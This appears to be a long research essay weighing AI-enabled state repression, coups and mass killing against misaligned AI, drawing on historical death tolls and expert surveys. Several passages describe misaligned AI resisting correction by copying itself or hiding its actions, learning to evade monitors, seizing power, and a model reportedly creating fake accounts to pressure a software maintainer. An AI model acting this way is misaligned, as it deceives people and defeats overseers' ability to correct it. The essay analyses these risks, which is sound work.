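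The most direct comparison is in *The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020). Autocracies that increased digital repression also tended to torture and kill more of their opponents. This is evidence against the hope that autocrats will reliably replace violence with digital repression, but it doesn't prove that surveillance causes killing, because a government in trouble may increase every kind of repression. All these studies cover ordinary repression, and none includes enough mass killings to show how surveillance affects their frequency.

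The number of people killed can also be the wrong measure of the harm a state does. China detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang with the help of digital surveillance. Governments that call its policies genocide have mainly cited forced birth prevention and mass detention.

### Taking power and keeping it

Someone who wants to seize power today needs help from soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could replace those people. A head of state could insist on military AI that obeys only them. A company insider could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup and carry out cyberattacks. The paper recommends that developers check models for hidden loyalties, share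 access to powerful systems more widely, and set rules against using AI for coups.

There is no known case of an AI-enabled coup, but some of its likely effects on killing are familiar. A change of leader came shortly before 44 percent of the state mass killings that Valentino studied. The evidence on coup attempts is less clear. Perkoski and Chenoweth write that countries with recent attempts had more mass killings, but coup attempts have the opposite sign in their table of the ten best predictors. An AI-enabled coup might also be fairly bloodless if nobody had any chance of resisting it.

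One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI when no humans could easily control it. The AI might then take power for itself. That risk gives would-be dictators a selfish reason to hold back, at least until they are confident the AI will obey them.

The longer-term worry is that a dictatorship might never end. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* notes that even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades before internal resistance, war or the dictator's death ended them. AI could help a regime survive resistance and war by detecting dissent and providing a military advantage. It might even be able to keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler dies.

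The article puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism at much less than 1 percent and mentions other estimates as high as 5 percent. The economist Bryan Caplan once estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. Estimates like these are personal judgements, and most of the danger they describe falls well beyond the next few decades.

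A regime can last longer without killing more people each year. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own citizens in the 38 years after Stalin's death than it did under him. Almost all the genocides and politicides on Harff's list began during or just after political upheaval, so a government that nobody could threaten might have less reason to kill.

Rulers who are firmly in control can still cause mass deaths. Stalin in 1932 and Mao in 1958 both had such control, and millions died in the famines partly because nobody could stop them. AI might have helped with one part of the problem, which was poor information. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) suggests that AI could improve autocrats' ability to process information, a long-standing weakness. Better harvest data could have prevented some of the early deaths in China, but it would have done little for people who starved after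 Mao had been warned.

### Rulers who no longer need workers

von Knebel reviewed research on why ruling elites ever agreed to share power. Part of the answer is that they needed large armies and educated workers, and had to offer something in return. Most European laws on universal suffrage came around the time of major wars. If machines do the fighting and most of the work, rulers lose that reason to keep their people satisfied.

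Easterly and colleagues described a similar problem twenty years ago. Economic development makes workers more productive, which in "cold-hearted" terms makes their lives more valuable to a ruler, but it also provides technology and organisation that make killing easier. AI could make killing easier still while making workers less valuable. The low rate of mass killing in rich countries might not last after automation if it depends on workers being valuable, but it might if it depends on democracy, education or courts.

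Oil states partly test whether governments that depend less on their people's labour kill more of them, since they can fund themselves from oil revenue instead of taxing workers. Most of the Gulf monarchies have stayed authoritarian, as von Knebel notes, but they have not carried out mass killings of their citizens. Iraq under Saddam Hussein was also rich in oil, and Harff attributes 180,000 deaths to its politicide of 1988 to 1991. Needing labour has not reliably restrained governments either. Nazi Germany starved millions of Soviet prisoners of war while its own factories were short of workers.

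Some replies to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* are sceptical that robots would free rulers from needing public support. One commenter argued that no number of robots could protect mines and factories from a truly hostile population, unless the government was willing to kill or drive out nearly everyone there. This argument also implies that a government with enough robots would have a motive for mass killing if it cared only about the mines. Another commenter identified the government's willingness to kill or expel people as the crux of the disagreement, which seems right, and there is no good way to measure that willingness in advance.

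### Democracies and defenders have AI too

Democracies will have better technology too. Von Knebel cites evidence that democracies have tended to win their wars, and that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 percent. Rich democracies could use these advantages to stay ahead in AI, although automation might remove some of those advantages.

AI can also help outsiders detect atrocities. Perkoski and Chenoweth suggest that phones and the internet have contributed to the decline in mass killing since the early 1990s by making such killing harder to hide. Faked videos could weaken that effect by letting governments dismiss real footage. Detection helps only if someone acts on it. In October 2025, researchers at Yale used satellite images to identify apparent massacres in El Fasher within days, but the killing continued.

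Giving dissidents AI tools from abroad might backfire. In the uprisings studied by Perkoski and Chenoweth, mass killing was nearly 25 times more likely when foreign states gave material support only to the dissidents. This must be a ratio of odds, since a risk of more than 4 percent cannot rise 25-fold. Foreign governments tend to back movements that are already in serious danger, so the aid probably explains only part of the difference. Training and advice may be safer than money or equipment.

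### How far the rate could move

The studies above allow some rough calculations of how much AI might change the number of state mass killings:

| If AI had this effect | Number multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Surveillance halved the number of uprisings | About 0.5 |
| All long-standing full democracies lost that status | About 1.2 |
| Soldiers never sided with nonviolent movements | About 1.2 |
| Nonviolent uprisings became as dangerous as violent ones | About 1.6 |
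| Every uprising met with mass killing | About 2.3 |

The first row is an assumption, and it also requires assuming that mass killings happen only in response to uprisings. The second uses the 11-point difference that Easterly and colleagues found and requires assuming that a quarter of countries are full democracies. The rest use the 308 uprisings that Perkoski and Chenoweth studied.

The third row assumes that soldiers defected in half of the nonviolent uprisings and that defection cut the odds of mass killing by 88 percent. To match the observed average of 23 percent, the risk would then have to be about 39 percent without defections and 7 percent with them. If no soldiers had defected, there would have been about 160 mass killings instead of 132.

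All of these figures depend on reading correlations as causes. They also leave out rulers' fear of defection, which may have prevented some massacres, and no dataset can record massacres that didn't happen. AI could also have several effects at once, such as making uprisings rarer but the response to each more violent.

The evidence suggests that AI could multiply the number of new state mass killings over the next few decades by between about 0.5 and 3. The upper end is a little above the range in the table because AI could also make crises more frequent or put more of the affected countries under autocratic rule. Changes of this size have happened without AI. The number of countries with a mass killing under way fell from 36 in 1992 to 11 in 2010, according to Perkoski and Chenoweth. The best guess is slightly above 1, because the evidence that obedient forces and autocracy would increase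 killing is better than the evidence that surveillance would replace it.

The range for deaths is much wider because the five largest episodes account for 71 percent of the killing in the data of Easterly and colleagues. A tenfold increase over the average since 1900 would mean about 8 million deaths a year, roughly two-thirds of the yearly toll of the Second World War, continuing indefinitely. None of the measured effects is nearly large enough to produce that. It would take something new, such as a lasting dictatorship that does not need most of its people.

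Even a small chance of such a regime can have a large effect on the average. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI multiplies yearly deaths by ten and a 90 percent chance that it changes nothing, the expected multiplier is 1.9. If the chance of the tenfold increase is only 1 percent, the expected multiplier drops to 1.09. The historical data cannot show which probability is closer to the truth.

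## Whether misaligned AI belongs with accidents

The historical argument for ranking AI accidents and misalignment below state misuse is that technological accidents have killed comparatively few people. This reasoning is fair for a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian, but applying it to an AI with goals of its own requires assuming that alignment failures resemble dam bursts and reactor fires.

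Misaligned AI resembles accidents in one way, which is that nobody wants either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups loss of control with malfunctions, which makes sense in terms of how the problem begins, since a misaligned AI would come from a training process that went wrong.

Misaligned AI differs from a dam or reactor failure in what can happen afterwards. The flood from the Banqiao dam ended when the reservoir had emptied, but a misaligned agent might resist attempts to correct it by copying itself, hiding what it was doing or recruiting people to help. Claude Mythos 5 has already created fake accounts to put pressure on a software maintainer.

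Some accidents also keep going after they start. The 1977 influenza virus, which probably escaped from research, spread around the world and circulated for decades. Viruses also evolve to evade immunity without any plan. A laboratory leak is therefore a closer comparison for misaligned AI than a burst dam.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind distinguish mistakes from misalignment by whether the AI knows it is causing harm. An AI running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. It is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They describe a misaligned AI as an adversary, and they expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misalignment or misuse, because ordinary testing and safety engineering work well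 against mistakes. The record of technological accidents supports their judgement about mistakes but has little bearing on adversaries.

"Knowingly" is broad enough in this definition to include a model with an instinctive bias from its training, and one that sincerely believes a harmful action is good. Many systems misaligned in this sense would never plot against anyone, so the comparison with a human enemy fits only some of them.

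The best reason to keep misalignment with accidents is that people might learn from small failures before large ones happen, as they did with aircraft. Shah and colleagues rely on something similar when they assume that AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps, which would let developers find flaws while the systems are still fairly weak. But they also warn that if developers use a monitor's verdicts to train an AI, it may learn to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. That would make misalignment different from accidents such as dam failures, where the faults do not adapt to avoid inspection.

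### Krueger's objection

In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that most of the risk AI poses to human survival is "structural", like climate change. Developers compete, cut corners on safety and accept some danger to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He objects to calling the resulting disaster an accident because that makes it sound unforeseeable and understates the developers' responsibility, and to calling it misuse because that suggests someone wanted to destroy the world, which almost nobody does.

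Several replies were about the word "accident". One commenter noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another pointed out that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Krueger answered that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two options.

A more useful reply proposed asking whether an AI did what its designers intended. That test handles most cases. But suppose two countries each order an AI to win a war, and everyone dies in the crossfire. The AIs followed their orders, and neither country necessarily misused its AI, so the commenter who raised this case conceded that the dichotomy between accident and misuse works badly for human extinction. Another commenter would count it as an accident if someone tried to become a dictator with an AI that then escaped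 control, because the would-be dictator's wishes no longer affect the outcome. That rule seems reasonable for classifying the outcome, but preventing the attempted coup would also have prevented the disaster.

The historical comparison has a similar gap, because neither the state killing total nor the accident total includes the 34 to 38.5 million battle deaths in Rummel's figures. Few if any of Europe's leaders in 1914 wanted a war that would kill 20 million people. If Krueger is right about where the danger lies, battle deaths may be some of the most relevant deaths.

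*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) also covers harm without a single culprit. It classifies risks by whose actions cause them, whether those people act together, and whether they act deliberately. Its example of diffuse responsibility is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People reversed the damage, but that might be harder if AI systems ran most of the economy.

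The strongest defence of the old categories is that different causes need different kinds of prevention. A commenter on Krueger's post gave the example of guns. Better safety rules can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, laws and security can prevent school shootings, and diplomacy can prevent wars. Krueger accepted that the distinction might help in a few contexts but thought AI was very unlike guns.

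### Ngo's case for a single category

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024) argued for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He said that people still use AI mostly as a tool, but that misusing a capable agent would mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. After that instruction, events could look the same as if the AI had chosen the goal.

Ngo thinks the technical defences overlap too. Developers need to monitor users for misuse and AIs for misalignment, and they can use many of the same tools for both. Finding an AI that is waiting for a chance to change its behaviour is similar to finding a backdoor, since in both cases a rare input triggers the change. An AI that sends another AI a harmful hidden message poses much the same problem as a person who tricks an AI into breaking its rules.

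Ngo also thinks that "misuse" hides larger differences. Someone worried about terrorists with biological weapons might want to keep powerful AI models closed, while someone worried about governments with such weapons might want open models, because the governments would have AI anyway and everyone else would need it for defence. Ngo would replace both categories with "misaligned coalitions", meaning groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders could oppose such a coalition without knowing whether a human or an AI was in charge.

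*AI-enabled coups* gives this view some support. It says that an AI could seize power for itself in mostly the same ways that a person could seize power with AI, and that audits, monitoring and good information security help against both.

Shah and colleagues keep the categories apart because the defences differ. They try to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them by restricting access and training models to refuse harmful requests. Those measures do little against a model that causes harm without being asked. To address misalignment, they want better supervision during training and safeguards that treat the AI as an untrusted insider. The two aims can conflict, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

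*Alignment is not all you need* suggests that the problems also differ in how they might change as AI improves. More competent systems should make fewer mistakes, and society can adapt many existing defences to deal with misuse, but researchers have worked on misalignment for years without finding a clear solution. People who class misalignment as a kind of accident might therefore expect progress in AI to fix it, when greater competence could make it more dangerous.

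Ngo is right about monitoring and about the importance of who is involved, but the cause still matters before a disaster begins, because a cruel ruler and a badly trained AI need different remedies. Neither replacing the ruler nor retraining the AI would fix both problems.

State misuse fits especially poorly into Shah and colleagues' scheme. They define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent. A government that builds its own AI to hunt dissidents is both user and developer, so its killings would be neither misuse nor misalignment under their definitions. Limiting access would not help, because the government already owns the system.

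### Sorting by who intends to kill

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways that AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. It sorts them first by whether anyone intended to kill, then sorts the intentional ones by whether the intent belonged to a state, another institution, an individual or an AI. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the earliest one on the list.

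Critch and Tsimerman count an extinction as intentional if it grew out of an intent to kill only some people. They borrow this idea from a rule in criminal law called transferred intent. If someone means to kill one person and kills a crowd, the law can treat all the deaths as murder.

In the story about states, governments program fleets of drones to attack automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. A small violation triggers a response, which triggers another, until almost everyone is dead. No leader wanted this, and the failure closely resembles a false nuclear alarm, but it counts as killing by states because of transferred intent. In the story about unintentional extinction, machines take over the economy and cover farmland with solar panels, and most people starve. Machines also kill protesters in that story, so applying the scheme takes some judgement, even though it was designed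 to cover every case.

One scheme groups an AI that decides to kill people with governments that do the same. On that view, the record of deliberate killing is evidence about misalignment as well as misuse, because it shows how much harm an organised group can do when it has a goal and nobody can stop it.

Only part of the record of state killing applies to misaligned AI. Many governments started killing when they feared losing power, and an AI might have a similar reason to remove people who could switch it off. But ethnic hatred and fanatical ideology also played a large part in past killings, and there is no particular reason to expect either in an AI unless it learns them from people. An AI would also face different practical limits. It would not have to persuade soldiers to shoot, but at first it would depend on people to run power stations and repair computers.

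### What happened to the large mammals

After ranking human catastrophes, Steinhardt looked at a second reference class, extinctions of other species, especially those that followed the arrival of humans. Using this class doesn't require settling the question of intent.

About 34 percent of mammals died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4 percent expected at the normal rate of extinction. Losses were heaviest among large mammals and lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defences.

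Researchers long disagreed about whether humans or a changing climate caused the extinctions. Steinhardt follows a 2006 review by Koch and Barnosky, who concluded that humans set them off in many places by hunting and perhaps by altering habitats, while climate affected when, where and how severely they happened. Humans caused almost all the losses in Australia and on most islands and were the main cause in North America, but climate mattered more in Eurasia.

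Predators rarely wipe out their prey. Prey evolve better defences, and predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans escaped both limits by moving quickly into places where animals had never met them and by eating many species. Humans could also cooperate and make tools. Steinhardt raised his forecast for AI partly because AI could have comparable advantages.

For modern extinctions, he grouped threatened species by their main threat and counted about 360 threatened by habitat destruction, 250 by invasive species and disease, 130 by hunting or fishing, and 40 by climate, pollution and natural disasters. So deliberate killing is the main threat to only about a sixth of them. Most of the others are in danger because people wanted land for something else or brought in a species from elsewhere.

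The analogy with AI is still weak. Humans create AI systems, can test them in laboratories and can decide how many to release, while mammoths had no such control over humans. Mammoths also could not discuss the threat or agree on a response, and the extinctions took thousands of years. The evidence also comes from a single newly capable species. Steinhardt found no data on whether more intelligent species generally drive others extinct. The closest study he found instead examined mammals' own risk of extinction, and reported that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cites animal extinction as an example of how hard it is to find any suitable reference class for extinction from AI.

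These extinctions show that a capable agent can destroy others without hating them, a possibility that a comparison between murders and mechanical failures leaves out.

### Does intent predict future harm?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* focuses on deliberate killing because it reveals what the killers ultimately want, and those goals should matter more as technology advances. The essay compares this with the law, which treats murder as worse than manslaughter partly because murder better predicts future harm. A civilisation with enormous control over nature would lose few people to disease, famine or faulty equipment, so most of its remaining harms would be ones somebody chose.

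This reasoning does not require the agent to be human. The essay names both fanatics with obedient AI and a superintelligent AI with fanatical values of its own as possible sources of astronomical harm. If an AI gains control over the future, then by the same argument, we should worry about its goals. Anyone who ranks human misuse above misalignment must also assume that humans will stay in control or that their goals are worse than the AI's.

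It is unclear whether people will stay in control of AI. A misaligned AI would be an unintended consequence of advanced technology, so the claim that such consequences will fade depends on developers solving alignment. Better technology does not always reduce accidents, either. If COVID-19 came from research, modern biology caused a larger accident than any dam failure could.

The essay's argument about cruelty is stronger. It reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries and analyses the 1,084 who met its criteria. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent held all three of the following views: people should create hell if it did not exist, the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. The figure was 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Answers to abstract questions in an online survey are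 poor evidence of what anyone would do with real power. But they suggest that some people value others' suffering for its own sake, which an AI with unusual goals would have no obvious reason to do.

Deaths are different, because indifferent agents can kill as many people as cruel ones. Stalin exported grain to pay for machinery while peasants starved. The essay briefly mentions a finer division into harm that agents seek, incidental harm and natural harm. Incidental harm could continue even as agents gained control over the world, if they knew about it and did not care, whether they were dictators or AIs. So for deaths, the argument applies about equally to human misuse and to misalignment.

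### One AI, three starting estimates

Suppose developers release an AI that seeks power, and someone wants a starting estimate of the chance that it kills at least 1 percent of humanity, about 82 million people, within 25 years.

A forecaster who treats misaligned AI as a technological accident could start from the Banqiao dam failure, which killed 230,000 people on the highest estimate. No larger accident is certain to have happened in the 126 years since 1900. An accident that killed 82 million would be about 350 times as large. If frequency falls in proportion to size, such an accident should happen about once in 44,000 years, which gives a chance of about 0.06 percent in 25 years. Allowing for a 21 percent chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory raises the estimate to about 1.1 percent.

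Another forecaster might treat the AI as a new great power. Two wars since 1900 have killed at least 1 percent of humanity, a rate of about 0.4 such wars per 25 years. If roughly ten great powers shared responsibility equally, each would account for a risk of about 4 percent. Starting the count in 1500 lowers this to about 1 percent, because the same two wars are spread over more than five centuries.

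The third forecaster compares the AI with a newly capable species. About 30 percent of mammals died out as humans spread, after subtracting the normal rate of extinction. Treating the arrival of AI as one such encounter gives an estimate of 30 percent. Spreading the same losses evenly over 40,000 years gives only about 0.02 percent for a 25-year period. Both figures are probably too low for the question, because extinction is a much worse outcome than losing 1 percent of the population.

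| Reference class | Choice within the class | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Technological accidents | COVID-19 had a natural origin | 0.06% |
| Technological accidents | 21% chance that COVID-19 came from research | 1.1% |
| Great powers | Wars since 1500 | 1% |
| Great powers | Wars since 1900 | 4% |
| Newly capable species | Losses spread evenly over time | 0.02% |
| Newly capable species | Arrival of AI counts as one encounter | 30% |

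The estimates differ by a factor of about 1,500, and the species class alone spans that whole range. Freitas-Groff found a similar spread when he combined reference classes in different ways. His starting estimates of the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction by 2070 ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Most of the classes he considered did not support odds above one half.

For an AI that plans and seeks power, 1 to 4 percent is the most defensible starting estimate, because great powers also have goals, make plans and respond to resistance. But that range applies if the AI is about as strong as one great power and its rivals can fight back. A much weaker AI would be easier to stop, and a much stronger one would make the comparison with extinct mammals more relevant. The range is also conditional on the AI seeking power. Estimating how likely developers are to build such a system requires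 evidence about AI training, which historical death tolls can't provide.

Deaths may also be the wrong thing to count. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AI would gain control over the resources humans now hold ranged from 5 to 60 percent, far higher than his estimates for extinction. An AI in control might have little reason to kill everyone. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, sparing people from the side effects of rapid industrial growth would probably delay an AI by less than a month and reduce its eventual resources by less than a billionth. Even a very slight wish to keep humans alive might prevent those deaths, though probably not deaths from other causes during a takeover.

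## What experts estimate for each cause of AI catastrophe

Researchers have surveyed specialists to estimate risks that death tolls can't measure. Most surveys cover only the risk from AI as a whole, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks separately in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

### How the study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They held three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

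To qualify, an expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79 percent were from Europe or North America. Nearly half worked at universities, while only nine worked at leading AI companies and 12 in government. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel also included risk managers from financial firms and staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

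Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 84 people rated weapons and cyberattacks, 80 rated concentration of power, and 125 rated misalignment. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify those efforts, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

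An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a total surveillance state or authoritarian rule that nobody could end. An outcome could therefore be catastrophic without killing anyone. One death is equivalent to $100,000 under the first two thresholds, which makes the financial threshold much easier to reach.

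One expert pointed out that a million software engineers losing $100,000-a-year jobs for a year would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another thought AI-assisted scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to more than $100 billion over five years. A comparison of death tolls leaves out financial losses like these.

### Misuse and misalignment in the results

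On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity, plus misalignment.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | Abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure |
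| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | Deliberate use by states, terrorists or criminals |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | Power and wealth gathering in few hands, public or private |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | AI acting against human goals or values |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | Races that lead companies or states to release unsafe AI |
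| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | AI that misleads people by mistake |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and the true risk could easily lie outside them. The average for weapons and cyberattacks was about 4 points higher than for misalignment, but that difference is not reliable. About as many people rated misalignment as rated dangerous capabilities, so the misalignment interval probably also extends about 5 points in each direction and overlaps heavily with the weapons interval.

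Saeri and colleagues grouped surveillance with disinformation and influence campaigns. This category was outside the top five for severity, as was the one closest to an ordinary accident, AI that fails because it isn't capable or robust enough. Experts estimated that each had between a 5 and 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations.

The state misuse categories ranked higher on a question that all 272 experts answered, which asked them to pick up to three risks that worried them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent of experts), concentration of power (23.5 percent), and disinformation and surveillance (22.1 percent).

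Concentration of power also seemed harder to reduce than most of the other risks in the table. The panel estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut its probability by about 40 percent, compared with almost 60 percent for competitive dynamics. One expert said this was because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to gain from it. The panel did not assess particular policies, so these estimates are only a rough guide to what would work.

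### Why the categories do not isolate state misuse

None of these percentages is an estimate for state misuse alone. The weapons and cyberattacks category ranges from national autonomous weapons programmes to one person misusing an ordinary AI tool. Concentration of power includes power held by companies, and some experts were clearly thinking about markets. One cited the ten largest companies' 38 percent share of the S&P 500 stock index, and another warned that dominant firms could bankrupt new AI laboratories.

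Experts also cited state misuse under other headings. One expert rating discrimination gave the treatment of Uyghurs as an example of severe harm. The category for false information covers only inadvertent errors, but one expert justified a rating by arguing that misleading information keeps fascist governments in power. For misalignment, one expert's examples ranged in severity from a coding agent deleting part of a company's database to an AI creating a virus that escapes and kills everyone.

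MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns that the overlaps also make it a mistake to combine the percentages into one overall probability. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. But one cyberattack could count under several headings, and one arms race could increase many of the risks at once, so the actual chance could be much lower.

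### Other surveys that separate the causes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by the end of 2050 at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the public at 35 percent.

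The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation by humans. This ranking puts ordinary failures much higher than the Delphi study does. The difference makes sense, because an accident that kills 50 people is far easier to imagine than one that kills a million. Military systems are hard to classify, as the Minab school strike showed.

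The two surveys also give different estimates of how likely serious harm is. In one, experts thought that if a major event happens, there is a one in four chance it will come by 2031, which implies about a 16 percent chance of one by then (0.62 × 0.25). The Delphi panel gave a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone, with the same financial threshold and a death threshold 20,000 times as high. Part of the gap may come from the Delphi study's use of averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, and from its inclusion of losses that build up through many small cases. The Delphi percentages are probably more useful for comparing risks than as literal probabilities.

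For a much larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, the estimates depended on the pace of progress:

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the experts' estimate for 2050 is half the ten percentage points that Steinhardt added for AI over 25 years. The question did not separate misuse from misalignment, so the answers don't show which the experts had in mind.

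Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian. The median expert also estimated about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This would be a disaster for the people in those countries, but it might not greatly increase the number of mass killings, judging by the earlier estimate that losing every long-standing full democracy would raise that number by about a fifth.

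*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the most direct comparison between human misuse and misalignment. It covers 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk. Of these, 43 wanted the field to direct more resources to preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the respondents leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Almost all of that lean came from people who expected AI capable of most jobs to arrive after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more resources.

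These answers show where respondents thought extra effort would help, not which risk they thought was larger. One respondent said they had focused on what seemed most neglected. A critic said the organisers had invited people from one intellectual circle and recommended essays that argued for prioritising the risk of human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The survey is good evidence that this group thinks human takeover is neglected, but weak evidence of how likely it is.

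National security professionals also put misuse first. In a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 72 percent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to the United States. The organisation's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* gives biological and cyber weapons as examples of such misuse. Since the question was about threats to the country, it would naturally draw attention to foreign enemies rather than to what the US government might do with AI.

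### What these surveys can and cannot measure

Experts can consider factors that base rates leave out. One member of the Delphi panel expected that by 2030 AI systems would complete software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours, and argued that a misaligned system with that ability could carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A list of past dam failures would not reveal that possibility. Other experts can also check the panelist's reasoning as well as the number.

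But people who choose to answer questions about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent, and a mean of 16.2 percent, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 percent on a similar question among the audience at a Harvard event, even before the event began. The wording was slightly different and AI had improved a lot since 2023, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap. It may also have affected the Delphi study, where only a fifth of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey.

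Large panels also provide less independent evidence than their size suggests, because the members read many of the same papers and follow the same news. The Delphi method further reduces independence by showing experts each other's reasons, although this also helps them correct misunderstandings. The problem is extreme for AI models because they learned from human writing. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) puts the 2023 question to such models, and their agreement with people adds little independent evidence. The paper's definition of malicious use also includes deliberately releasing uncontrolled AI agents, which combines human intent with loss of control.

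Experts disagree a great deal. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. Individual forecasts for extinction from AI varied far more, from about one in a million to 37 percent, even without the highest and lowest 5 percent of answers and seven people who answered zero.

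Discussion has not reliably closed such gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to bring together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. More recently, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts about AI, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

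Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a comparable record on catastrophes. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent every five years and another at 1 percent. After five years without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the second person by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 / 0.90). Reaching 20 to 1 would take almost 160 years without one.

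The Delphi panel will get somewhat better feedback on its estimates because it rated so many risks. Under business as usual, it gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030 and the other six more than 5 percent. Adding these figures gives the expected number of risks that will cause a catastrophe, which is at least 2.1 even if the risks are related, but it doesn't give the overall probability of a catastrophe. If none has occurred by then, the panel was probably too pessimistic, though a strong correlation between the risks would make that conclusion less certain.

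### Where the experts and the historical record agree

The experts and the historical record both suggest that deliberate use of AI could cause enormous harm. Rummel's fifteen deadliest regimes, about one every six years, each killed at least a million people, and no technological accident is certain to have killed that many. The Delphi panel is therefore reasonable to worry more about weapons and concentrated power than about AI that works badly.

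In both the forecasts and the historical record, accidents also matter more among smaller events. Forecasters expect infrastructure errors to be one of the most likely causes of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths, and accidents that kill a few people at a time already cause far more deaths each year than governments do.

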